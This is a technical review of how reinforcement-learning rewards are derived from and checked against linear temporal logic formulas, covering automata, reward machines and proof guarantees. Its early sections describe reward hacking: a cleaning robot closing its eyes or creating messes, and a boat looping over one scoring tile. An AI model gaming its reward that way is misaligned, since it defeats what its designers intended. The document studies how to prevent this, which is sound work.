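# Formal verification of reward design in reinforcement learning with linear temporal logic: what prior work covers and what it leaves unchecked

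## Rewards, temporal logic and what there is to verify

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, computed by a program that someone has to write. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for exact statements about behaviour over time, for instance that a system eventually reaches one state and never enters another. Formal verification means proving, usually with an algorithm, that a system satisfies such a statement.

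Many researchers have combined RL and LTL, mostly by computing the reward from an LTL formula. Whether any of them has verified the reward depends on what "a verified reward" means. The phrase can mean at least four things, which take some formal concepts to distinguish, and proving one does not prove the others.

### Rewards, and how they go wrong

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a starting state, and a transition function $T$, where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the agent lands in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent chooses its actions using a policy $\pi$, which maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. A reward function $r$ assigns a number to each pair of state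 and action.

The agent's aim is a high return, which is the total reward of a run with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. The value of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is its expected return, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

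Discounting can make an agent that maximises return choose an action that is less likely to reach the target, as a four-state MDP shows in the tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). From the start, action $a_1$ leads with probability 1/2 to a target state, where the agent stays forever, and otherwise to a dead end. Action $a_2$ leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the target with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. The reward is 1 for every step in the target. The expected discounted return is $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$ for $a_1$ and $\varepsilon\gamma^2/((1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon))$ for $a_2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, these are 4.5 and roughly 2.8, so the agent chooses $a_1$, even though $a_2$ reaches the target with probability 1.

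Other rewards miss their purpose more crudely. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes. The designer wants a clean office, but the robot can collect full reward at every step by closing its eyes. This earns more than cleaning would while dirt is still in view. If the designer instead rewards the robot for each mess it cleans up, the robot has a reason to make messes.

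Reward hacking means obtaining high reward without doing what the designer intended. Alechina and Logan, in the lecture slides *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, call this "reward gaming" and use "reward hacking" to mean tinkering with the reward until the agent seems to behave. In their example of gaming, a boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and it learns to shuttle back and forth over one tile instead of sailing round the course.

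Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the reward the agent trains on. The pair is hackable if the proxy ranks some policy $\pi'$ above another policy $\pi$ while the true reward ranks $\pi$ above $\pi'$. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each clean room in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never reverses the true order. It does turn some differences into ties (a clean kitchen scores the same as a dirty one) and some ties into differences (it ranks "attic only" above "kitchen only", which have the same true reward). A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks "attic only" above "bedroom and kitchen", which has a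 higher true reward. The definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all stochastic policies are considered, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition, which counts a policy as reward hacking when it results from optimising the proxy and earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

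Both definitions need the true reward, but a designer who had written it down would usually train on it. Checking a reward requires a second statement of the task to compare it with, and a temporal-logic formula can serve this purpose.

### Linear temporal logic

Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that writing a reward by hand mixes up two jobs: saying what the agent should accomplish, and giving it hints that make learning quick. For a warehouse robot that must reach a target and avoid obstacles, they write the first job down as "Eventually $g$ ∧ Always ¬$o$". In the notation of LTL, and with the names changed, this is

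$$\mathsf{F}\,goal \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg trap$$

The symbol ∧ is "and", and ¬ is "not". The words *goal* and *trap* are atomic propositions, statements that are simply true or false at each step. Everything else in LTL comes from combining them. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, start from "not", "or" and two temporal operators, X (next) and U (until). A formula is true or false of an infinite sequence $w = w_0 w_1 w_2 \dots$, where each $w_i$ is the set of atomic propositions that hold at step $i$. Writing $w^i$ for the part of the sequence from step $i$ onwards, the rules are:

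- $w$ satisfies an atomic proposition $a$ if $a$ is in $w_0$.
- $w$ satisfies $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ if $w^1$ satisfies $\varphi$.
- $w$ satisfies $\psi\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$ if there is some $i \ge 0$ for which $w^i$ satisfies $\varphi$, and $w^j$ satisfies $\psi$ for every $j < i$.

"Eventually $\varphi$", written $\mathsf{F}\varphi$, abbreviates $true\ \mathsf{U}\ \varphi$. "Always $\varphi$", written $\mathsf{G}\varphi$, abbreviates $\neg\mathsf{F}\neg\varphi$, meaning that there is no later point at which $\varphi$ fails.

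Now read the example formula on three runs, with ∅ for a step at which neither proposition holds.

- Run A: ∅, ∅, {goal}, ∅, ∅, and then ∅ for ever. The agent reaches the goal at the third step and never meets the trap, so the run satisfies the formula. The agent does not have to stay at the goal. To require that, one would write $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}\,goal$, which run A violates.
- Run B: ∅, {goal}, {trap}, and then ∅ for ever. The first half of the formula holds and the second fails, so the run violates the formula.
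- Run C: ∅ for ever. The agent stays clear of the trap but never gets to the goal, so this run violates the formula too.

Runs B and C fail in different ways. The first three steps of run B guarantee failure, whatever happens next. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) calls such a beginning a "bad prefix", and a beginning that guarantees success a "good prefix". Run C has no bad prefix because the agent might still reach the goal after any step, and run A has no good prefix because it might still reach the trap. In the terms of *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026), F needs a witness in finite time, while G holds unless something violates it in finite time. A finite log of the agent's behaviour can therefore show that run B fails, but it can never show that run A succeeds or that run C fails.

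Many RL tasks come in episodes that end. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) studied a version of the logic for finite runs, LTLf, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The syntax is the same, but every position in the rules above must lie before the end of the run, as *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) sets out clause by clause. So *goal* must come before the episode ends, *trap* matters only until then, and a finite version of run C definitely fails. At the last step $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ is false for every $\varphi$, since there is no next step.

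Moving from infinite to finite runs can change a formula's meaning a lot. Over infinite runs, $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,goal$ means that the agent visits the goal infinitely often. Over a finite run, it means only that the last step is a goal step, and so does $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}\,goal$. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) repeats De Giacomo and Vardi's warning that directly nesting temporal operators gives uninteresting formulas in LTLf. A designer who copies a formula from an infinite-run paper into an episodic task may well specify a different task from the one intended.

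Signal temporal logic (STL) differs from LTL in that its atoms are inequalities over real-valued signals, its operators can carry time limits (reach the goal within ten seconds), and a formula evaluates to a number, called robustness, as well as to true or false. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes robustness as roughly the signed distance the signal can be moved before the formula's truth value changes. The robustness of an inequality such as $x - 3 > 0$ is $x - 3$, and the robustness of an "and" is the minimum of the robustness of its two sides (*Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification*, 2017). G takes the minimum over time, and F takes the maximum.

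Suppose a robot must at some point come within 0.3 metres of the goal and must always stay at least 0.5 metres from the trap. On one run, its closest approach is 0.1 metres to the goal and 0.6 metres to the trap. The two requirements score 0.2 and 0.1, and the whole formula scores the lower of the two, 0.1. If the robot's closest approach to the trap had been 0.45 metres, the formula would have scored −0.05, meaning that the robot came 5 centimetres too close.

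Many researchers have used robustness as a reward, but it depends on the history of the run, as Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) point out in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*. Standard RL algorithms assume that the reward depends on the present state, and the robot's present position does not show how close it once came to the trap. LTL has the same problem in a simpler form, and the usual remedy is an automaton.

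### From formula to machine

Formulas use propositions such as *goal* and *trap*, while an MDP has only states. The labelling function $L$ links the two by mapping each state to the set of atomic propositions that are true in it. This function is the formula's only connection to the world, though it is easy to skip over in a paper. For example, we could replace the cleaning robot's reward with the formula $\mathsf{F}\,clean$. If the label *clean* comes from the robot's own camera and means that the camera detects no dirt, the robot can satisfy the formula by blocking the camera, just as it could earn the reward that way.

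An automaton is a finite machine that reads the labels one at a time and tracks the status of the formula. For $\mathsf{F}\,goal \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg trap$, three states are enough: "waiting", "goal seen" and "trap seen". The automaton starts in "waiting" and stays there while the label is ∅. A label with *goal* but not *trap* moves it to "goal seen". Any label with *trap* moves it from either state to "trap seen", where it stays forever. The only accepting transition is the loop from "goal seen" back to itself. Under the Büchi condition, the automaton accepts a run if some accepting transition occurs infinitely often. Run A repeats the accepting loop forever, so the automaton accepts it. The automaton rejects run B, which ends up in "trap seen", and run C, which stays in "waiting".

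In this automaton, the current state and the label always determine the next state. Some formulas have no deterministic Büchi automaton. One is $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}\,goal$, for which a Büchi automaton has to guess when *goal* will start to hold permanently. Hahn and colleagues therefore use limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which can make such guesses only before entering their final part. That part contains all accepting transitions, and every move within it is deterministic. Every LTL formula can still be translated into an automaton of this kind.

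The product MDP runs the environment and the automaton together. Its states are pairs $(s,q)$ of an environment state and an automaton state. For a deterministic automaton with transition function $\delta$, the product moves from $(s,q)$ to $(s',q')$ under action $a$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$ if $q' = \delta(q, L(s))$, and with probability 0 otherwise. The automaton state serves as memory. The same stretch of corridor is now two states, one with the automaton in "waiting" and one with it in "goal seen", and the policy and the reward can differ between them. Jothimurugan and colleagues give walking to a place and back as an example of a task that no reward on environment states and actions alone can express, because the right reward halfway along depends on which leg of the trip the agent is on.

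A reward machine has the same kind of memory but outputs numbers instead of accepting or rejecting. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of machine states, a rule for moving between them based on the current label, and a rule that assigns a reward (or a whole reward function) to each move. The running example is an office robot that must deliver coffee without breaking any decorations. The machine moves to its second state when the robot picks up coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If the robot steps on a decoration, the episode ends with no reward. The reward depends on the environment state and the machine state together, so standard RL algorithms apply to the pair. One limit is that a reward machine cannot count without bound, so it cannot give a reward that depends on how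 many times the agent has visited a state.

A reward machine need not agree with a formula. For example, the three-state automaton above can be made into a reward machine that outputs 1 on the move from "waiting" to "goal seen" and 0 on every other move. At $\gamma = 0.9$, run A has a return of 0.81. Run B has a return of 0.9 because it reaches the goal one step sooner, and its visit to the trap does not reduce that return. The coffee reward machine avoids this problem only because the episode ends when the robot delivers the coffee.

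Model checking algorithmically determines whether every run of a model satisfies a formula, or the probability that a run does. For a yes-or-no answer, the usual method is to build an automaton for the negated formula and search the model for a run that this automaton accepts; any such run is a counterexample. For an MDP, fixing a policy gives a Markov chain, for which one can compute the probability of satisfying the formula. In the four-state example, the policy that chooses $a_1$ satisfies "eventually reach the target" with probability 0.5, and the policy that chooses $a_2$ satisfies it with probability 1. If no policy is given, the algorithm searches the product MDP for accepting end components, which are regions where the agent can remain forever and where any run that remains satisfies the formula. The highest probability of eventually settling in one of these regions is the highest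 probability of satisfying the formula.

Model checking is PSPACE-complete for both LTL and LTLf, as De Giacomo and Vardi note, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. A bigger problem for RL is that the computation needs the transition probabilities, and people turn to RL largely because they do not have them.

### Four claims

"A verified reward" can mean four different things. The division into four is for clarity, and the field has not agreed on it.

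1. Reward property: the reward function has some stated property, for instance that the reward is negative whenever the car is damaged.
2. Faithfulness: every policy that maximises the return also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.
3. Policy satisfaction: the trained policy satisfies the formula, either for certain or with some stated probability.
4. Intent: the formula matches what the designer wants.

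A reward property concerns the values that the reward function gives, and one can sometimes prove it without knowing how the environment behaves. The proof may still not show that the reward is a good one. For example, the reward machine that scored run B higher is a bad reward even though it never gives a positive reward on a step into the trap.

Most theory in this area is about faithfulness. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) states a strong version of it. The translation from a formula to a new objective may use the states, actions, starting state and labels, but not the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. The translation preserves optimality if, whatever the transition probabilities are, every policy that is optimal for the new objective is also optimal for the formula. A reward of 1 per step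 in the target fails this test on the four-state MDP, where it favours the coin flip.

Faithfulness covers only optimal policies, so a faithful reward can still rank two suboptimal policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues' definition forbids this. They chose the stricter condition partly because RL in practice often stops at a suboptimal policy.

So a faithful reward does not guarantee that the policy satisfies the formula. Training may stop early or get stuck, and sometimes even the best possible policy satisfies the formula only part of the time. A policy can also satisfy the formula despite an unfaithful reward, because the bad shortcut does not exist in its environment. That policy would pass a check, but the flaw would remain in the reward if someone reused it in another environment.

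The intent claim cannot be proved, because the proof would have to start from what the designer wants, which is not a formal object. The robot whose *clean* label comes from its camera could have a faithful reward and a policy that provably satisfies its formula while the office stays dirty. Ambadkar (2026), summarising a thesis also called *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, names coarse or under-specified formulas as a limit on the practical use of the whole approach.

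Researchers disagree about which claim to verify, and three views recur. One is that we should verify the translation from formula to rewards. Alur and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which turns the formula into an automaton, forms its product with the MDP, attaches rewards to the product's transitions so that the return roughly captures acceptance, and runs an off-the-shelf RL algorithm. A single proof that this procedure yields faithful rewards would remove the need to inspect each reward it produces, but whether the rewards are faithful depends on how closely the return captures acceptance.

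Another view is that one should verify the reward function itself, since many rewards were never derived from a logical formula. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that someone must program the reward function even when the agent acts in the real world, so it can usually be inspected, unlike the transition probabilities. Amodei and colleagues had already listed formal verification of parts of the system as one possible defence against reward hacking, but cautioned that it would not catch every bug.

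The remaining view is that one should check the policy, since it is what acts in the world, and treat the reward only as a means of training it. Alur and colleagues see an advantage of logical specifications in that anyone can test a learned policy against the formula, regardless of how the training went. Such a test needs a model of the environment or a great many runs, and it may not be feasible for a policy that is a large neural network. When it succeeds, it covers errors from both the reward and the training, at least for the modelled environment.

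## Deriving the reward from the formula: control policy synthesis

Control policy synthesis means computing a policy from a formula. The designer supplies an LTL formula and a labelling function, a program generates the reward, and a learning algorithm uses that reward to find a policy that is as likely to satisfy the formula as the environment allows. There is a good case that nobody needs to check the generated reward.

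Checking a handwritten reward tells us only about that reward, while a theorem about the program that generates rewards covers every formula and every finite MDP. The theorem has to establish that the generated rewards are faithful, and older results supply the rest. Every LTL formula can be translated into an automaton, and Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, converges to an optimal policy on a finite MDP if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink suitably. If the theorem holds, the reward is just an intermediate quantity in a calculation already proved correct, and the designer can concentrate on the formula and the labels.

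### The procedure on three cells

Suppose a robot moves on three cells in a row, with a trap on the left and a goal on the right. It starts in the middle, where it can stay put, which always works, or try to move right, which takes it to the goal with probability 0.9 and to the trap with probability 0.1. It always returns from the goal to the middle one step later, and it can never leave the trap. The formula is $\mathsf{F}\,goal \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg trap$, as before.

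The best policy moves right until the robot has reached the goal once, then stays in the middle forever, which satisfies the formula with probability 0.9. A policy that depends only on the robot's cell cannot do this. If it ever moves right from the middle, it will do so again after each return, and the robot ends up in the trap with probability 1. If it never moves right, the robot never reaches the goal.

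The procedure finds the good policy in five steps.

1. Translate the formula. This gives the automaton with the states "waiting", "goal seen" and "trap seen". Some schemes mark accepting states instead of accepting transitions, and in that version "goal seen" is the accepting state.
2. Form the product. Its states are pairs such as (middle, waiting) and (middle, goal seen). The learner does not have to build a table of them, as Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) point out in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*. It stores the current automaton state and updates it by reading the label of the robot's cell, which takes no knowledge of the 0.9 and the 0.1.
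3. Attach rewards. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give a reward of $1-\gamma_B$ in every pair whose automaton state is accepting and 0 in every other pair. They discount by $\gamma_B$ after an accepting pair and by $\gamma$ after any other, with $\gamma$ much closer to 1. In their experiments $\gamma_B = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.99999$.
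4. Run an ordinary learning algorithm. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,q,a)$ of the best return available after taking action $a$ in the pair $(s,q)$. After each step to a new pair $(s',q')$ it applies the update below, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $R_B$ and $\Gamma_B$ are the reward and the discount factor of the pair that the robot has just left.
5. Read off the policy. In each pair, choose the action with the highest estimate.

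$$Q(s,q,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,q,a) + \alpha\left[R_B + \Gamma_B \max_{a'} Q(s',q',a')\right]$$

The resulting policy is "move right" in (middle, waiting) and "stay" in (middle, goal seen). On the real robot, the automaton must run alongside the policy as its memory.

This reward also ranks the three runs from earlier correctly, whereas the handmade reward machine ranked B above A. Run A, which reaches the goal and avoids the trap, has a return of almost exactly 1. Run B, which reaches the goal and then the trap, has a return of about 0.01, and run C, which reaches neither, has a return of 0.

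Run B's 0.01 comes from the trap cell. In this construction the automaton reads a cell's label when the robot leaves it, so for one step the robot is in the trap while the automaton is still in "goal seen", and the reward is positive. A check of the property "no positive reward in the trap" would therefore find a violation, but this is a false alarm because the reward is far too small to make the trap worth visiting. A property check on a generated reward can thus fail for reasons unrelated to whether the reward is a good one.

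### Making "for ever" count

The hard part is step 3. Acceptance depends on whether the run visits accepting states infinitely often, while a discounted return depends mostly on what happens early. Bozkurt and colleagues' return for a run through the pairs $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ is

$$G = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} R_B(x_i) \prod_{j=0}^{i-1} \Gamma_B(x_j)$$

If every pair from the start is accepting, the return is $(1-\gamma_B)(1 + \gamma_B + \gamma_B^2 + \dots)$, which equals 1 for any $\gamma_B$ because the reward $1-\gamma_B$ exactly offsets the discounting. A run that visits accepting pairs only $b$ times has a return of at most $1-\gamma_B^b$. At $\gamma_B = 0.99$, this bound is about 0.10 for ten visits and 0.63 for a hundred. A run that keeps accepting for a long time and then stops can therefore still have a high return, and $\gamma_B$ has to be close enough to 1 to keep that return low.

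The second discount factor keeps long gaps between accepting pairs from greatly reducing the return. Suppose a run visits an accepting pair, spends 50 steps elsewhere, and repeats this cycle forever. It satisfies the formula, so its return should be close to 1. With $\gamma_B = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.99999$, the return is 0.95. If both factors were 0.99, it would be 0.025. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore require that $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma_B)$ goes to 0 as $\gamma$ goes to 1, which makes the discounting at ordinary steps negligible compared with that at accepting ones.

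They prove that, under this condition, the value of every policy on the product converges to the policy's probability of producing an accepting run. The proof splits the runs into those that settle in a region with accepting pairs and those that settle in a region without any. The expected return of the first group tends to 1. Runs in the second group can earn rewards only before they settle, and the bound $1-\gamma_B^b$ makes this reward tend to 0.

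In the three-cell example, the good policy has a value of 0.90, which matches its satisfaction probability. The policy that always moves right satisfies the formula with probability 0, but at $\gamma_B = 0.99$ it has a value of about 0.15 because it collects reward between first reaching the goal and eventually falling into the trap. This value converges to 0 as $\gamma_B$ approaches 1, and is about 0.02 at $\gamma_B = 0.999$.

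Since there are only finitely many deterministic policies on a finite product, there is a smallest gap between two different satisfaction probabilities. Once $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that every value lies within half that gap of the true probability, an optimal policy for the reward is also optimal for the formula. In fact the argument gives more than faithfulness, because beyond this threshold the reward never reverses the order of any two of these policies. (This does not contradict Skalse and colleagues' result that nearly all pairs of rewards are hackable, which concerns the set of all stochastic policies.)

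The weak point is that the threshold depends on transition probabilities the learner does not have. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a good enough $\gamma$ exists, and then pick two numbers. I would not call the reward in any particular run "correct by construction" on this basis alone, though the numbers seem to have worked well in their tests.

In one of these tests, a robot moves on a grid of 20 cells. It moves as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The formula $(\mathsf{FG}\,a \vee \mathsf{FG}\,b) \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg c$ requires the robot to eventually stay for good in a safe region, labelled $a$ or $b$, and never enter an unsafe cell, labelled $c$. The automaton has 4 states, so the product has 80. After 100,000 episodes of 100 steps, the learned policy avoids the shortest route from the corner, which has a 0.2 probability of leading into an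 unsafe cell, and takes a longer route that satisfies the formula with probability 1. The learned estimates were visibly off for the two cells from which the satisfaction probability is only 0.8. Bozkurt and colleagues attribute this to the variance of the return, which is 1 when a run from those cells succeeds and 0 when it fails.

This formula also shows how the limited guessing in a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton works in practice. The automaton has to guess whether $a$ or $b$ will hold forever, and the product turns that guess into an extra action for the agent. Under the learned policy, the agent waits until the robot is in a safe region, then makes the guess that matches the label. It cannot undo a wrong guess during an episode, but it can make a better one in the next.

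### Turning acceptance into reaching a state

Hahn and colleagues had already proposed a construction with the same effect. They add one extra state $t$ to the product. Every accepting transition leads to $t$ with probability $1-\zeta$ and proceeds as normal with probability $\zeta$, and the agent earns reward only for reaching $t$. The chance of avoiding $t$ through $k$ accepting transitions is $\zeta^k$, so a run that would take accepting transitions forever reaches $t$ with probability 1, and a run that would take only $k$ of them reaches $t$ with probability $1-\zeta^k$. This is Bozkurt and colleagues' bound with $\zeta$ in place of $\gamma_B$, and the two schemes coincide if $\gamma = 1$.

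However, setting $\gamma = 1$ can cause problems for Q-learning. Suppose that all estimates on the three cells start at 1. An update for staying in (middle, waiting) replaces the old estimate with the best estimate in the same pair, which is 1. The estimate for the trap also stays at 1, since the robot never leaves it. Moving right therefore keeps an estimate of 1, although its correct value is 0.9. The two actions stay tied, so the estimates give no basis for choosing to move right over standing still forever. Bozkurt and colleagues raise this problem in general terms as their reason for discounting ordinary steps too. With $\gamma = 0.99999$, the false estimates shrink, but slowly. The estimate for the trap takes about 10,500 updates at full step size to fall from 1 to 0.9.

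Hahn and colleagues prove that, for any $\zeta$ above some threshold, every policy that maximises the probability of reaching $t$ also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. In their proof, $f$ is the largest expected number of accepting transitions that any policy can collect before the run settles, and $\delta$ is the gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Any $\zeta$ with $(1-\zeta) f < \delta$ is high enough. For the three cells, $f$ is 20 and $\delta$ is 0.9, so any $\zeta$ above 0.955 works, but we needed the 0.9 and the 0.1 to calculate this.

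If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, the theorem holds for every $\zeta$ between 0 and 1, but the learner may still need a high value. Hahn and colleagues built a 41-state model with a single decision. Action $a$ leads through a long chain of accepting transitions into a region with none, so it always fails. Action $b$ leads through a chain with no accepting transitions into an accepting region, so it always succeeds. They trained Q-learning for 20,000 episodes at each of several values of $\zeta$. At low values, the run nearly always reached $t$ from the chain after $a$, the estimates for the two actions were the same, and a policy that mixed them satisfied the formula with probability 0.5. At higher values, the learner picked $b$ and the probability jumped to 1. The estimate for $a$ reached its true value of 0 only at $\zeta = 0.9999$. Action $b$ is strictly better than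 $a$ at every $\zeta$, so the theorem holds, but at low values the difference was too small for the learner to detect.

### Penalties, and several goals at once

The earliest of these reward schemes uses penalties. In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) translate the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs $(G_i, B_i)$ of sets of states, and a run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it visits $G_i$ infinitely often and $B_i$ only finitely often. For each pair, they define a reward that is positive in $G_i$, negative in $B_i$ and 0 elsewhere. They train one policy per pair and then check which policies succeed.

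Their theorem assumes that some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. They claim that, for at least one pair, every optimal policy then does so too if the discount factor is high enough and the penalty is large enough. The proof, in an appendix, relies on a proposition that they state without proof. Hahn and colleagues later gave counterexamples to the theorem.

The three-cell example shows why the assumption also matters. It has one pair, with "goal seen" as the good state and "trap seen" as the bad one, and the best policy succeeds with probability only 0.9. Moving right then has an expected return proportional to 0.9 times the reward minus 0.1 times the penalty. If the penalty is more than nine times the reward, this return is negative, and the optimal policy is to stand still and never reach the goal. The advice to use "a large enough penalty" is therefore wrong for this task.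 Sadigh and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that suitable weights maximise the satisfaction probability when it is below 1.

In the first experiment, an agent on a 5×5 grid must visit regions A and B infinitely often and avoid region C, written $\mathsf{GF}A \wedge \mathsf{GF}B \wedge \mathsf{G}\neg C$. Each action moves the agent in one of two directions, with probability 0.4 each, or leaves it in place, with probability 0.2. With rewards of 500 and −500, a discount factor of 0.98 and 600 trials of 200 steps, the learner found a policy that satisfies the formula. The policy sometimes takes different actions in the same cell, depending on the automaton state.

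Their second experiment is a network of two traffic signals, with a product of 11,840 states. Two of the queues must eventually stay at 30 vehicles or fewer, two others must be short infinitely often, and one signal has a minimum duration. A controller they computed from an approximate traffic model failed to satisfy the formula on the true model. After further learning on that model, it "empirically often satisfies" the formula, but they report no probability.

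For tasks with several recurring goals, like A and B on the grid, Hasanbeig and colleagues instead use an automaton with several accepting sets, each of which a run must visit infinitely often. The program keeps a list of the sets that the run still has to visit. The agent earns a positive reward for entering a set on the list, and the program then removes that set. When the agent enters the last set on the list, the program refills the list with all the sets except that one. An agent that stays in A therefore earns one reward and nothing more until it visits B.

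Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that on a finite MDP an optimal policy for this reward maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The proof relies on the expected return being equal to the satisfaction probability times a factor that is the same for all policies. This is not true in general when the discount factor is constant. In the earlier four-state MDP, where the agent chooses between a coin flip and a slow but certain route, the ratio of return to probability is 9 for the coin flip and about 2.8 for the slow route. They assume a "properly tuned" discount and suggest one that is below 1 only on steps that earn a reward. With that discount, waiting no longer reduces the return, which gives the right answer in this example. The theorem seems to depend on this tuning more than its statement suggests.

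If no policy can satisfy the formula, their learner still converges to a policy that visits as many different accepting sets as possible. For finite MDPs, they also compute, alongside training, the probability that the policy satisfies the formula, which is the certificate in their title.

They extend the method to continuous states with neural networks, but they test this version only in experiments and prove no guarantees for it. They also change the reward by adding a small random number at every step, to break the symmetry between the network's weights. The agent therefore receives a small reward even when it makes no progress on the formula, so a proof about the original reward does not cover this one.

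### Learning the model instead

Estimating the transition probabilities also avoids most of these difficulties. In *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, Fu and Topcu (2014) have the agent count how often each action leads to each state. A state becomes "known" when the agent has seen enough transitions from it for the estimates to be accurate. The planner combines all unknown states into one fictitious state that counts as a success. The agent's current policy is then either close to optimal or likely to reach an unknown state, where the agent can learn more about the transitions.

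Once every state is known, the program finds the accepting end components of the learned product and computes a policy that maximises the probability of entering one within $T$ steps. This is equivalent to giving an undiscounted reward of 1 on first entry, so no discount factor or penalty needs tuning. In the three-cell example, the robot enters such a component when it returns to the middle after visiting the goal, and $T = 2$ is enough.

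Their theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy's chance of success is within $3\varepsilon$ of the best possible after a number of steps polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, $T$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The number of samples does not depend on the size of the automaton, which can be exponential in the length of the formula. The user must supply a $T$ long enough for the optimal policy to come within $\varepsilon$ of its eventual success probability. The required $T$ again depends on the unknown environment, though Fu and Topcu suggest estimating an upper bound or starting from 1 and increasing it.

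They tested the method on an eight-state MDP in which the agent must visit one particular state infinitely often. The best policy succeeds with probability 0.22445 from the start. With a permitted error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, learning took 55,321 steps and gave a policy that succeeds with probability 0.22. With a permitted error of 0.01, it took 274,968 steps and gave the optimal policy. The policy was already optimal at step 204,468, so the last 70,500 steps served only to establish that it was within the permitted error.

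The drawback is that the agent has to store a model of the whole environment. Bozkurt and colleagues say this restricts the approach to small state spaces, so they prefer model-free methods, which learn the policy without estimating the probabilities.

### Compiling other languages into reward machines

*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) proposes reward machines as a common format for rewards written in various formal languages, including regular expressions and versions of LTL. A formula over finite runs translates into a finite automaton whose state shows, after each step, whether the run so far satisfies the formula. Attaching numerical rewards to the automaton's transitions turns it into a reward machine. A learning algorithm can then exploit the machine's structure, for instance by using one experience to update the estimates for every machine state, or by adding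 intermediate rewards automatically.

A correct translation of the formula into a reward machine can still leave the reward values open. Take $\mathsf{F}\,goal \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg trap$ again, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step where the run so far satisfies the formula, run A has a return of 8.1 and run B has 0.9, which is the right order. If it gives a reward of 1 only the first time, it is equivalent to the faulty handmade machine, which ranks B above A. Both machines track the formula exactly. Compiling a reward machine from a formula therefore guarantees less than the schemes above, whose theorems cover the reward values as well as the automaton.

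### What the proofs cover

The theorems differ in which of the four claims about "a verified reward" they support, and under what conditions.

| Scheme | Claim that the theorem concerns | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sadigh and colleagues | Faithfulness, when success with probability 1 is possible | High enough discount factor, large enough penalty; counterexamples exist |
| Fu and Topcu | Policy satisfaction, up to a stated error and confidence | Finite MDP, suitable time horizon $T$ |
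| Hahn and colleagues | Faithfulness | Finite MDP, $\zeta$ above an unknown threshold (any $\zeta$ if success with probability 1 is possible) |
| Hasanbeig and colleagues | Faithfulness | Finite MDP, properly tuned discount factor |
| Bozkurt and colleagues | Faithfulness, with values that approach the satisfaction probabilities | Finite MDP, $\gamma$ above an unknown threshold |

The theorems do not and cannot address intent. All five groups proved their results on paper, and none reports a computer-checked proof. Given what happened to the theorem about Rabin pairs, this seems like a gap in the argument that one proof makes further checks unnecessary. If the proof is wrong, every reward that depends on it loses its guarantee.

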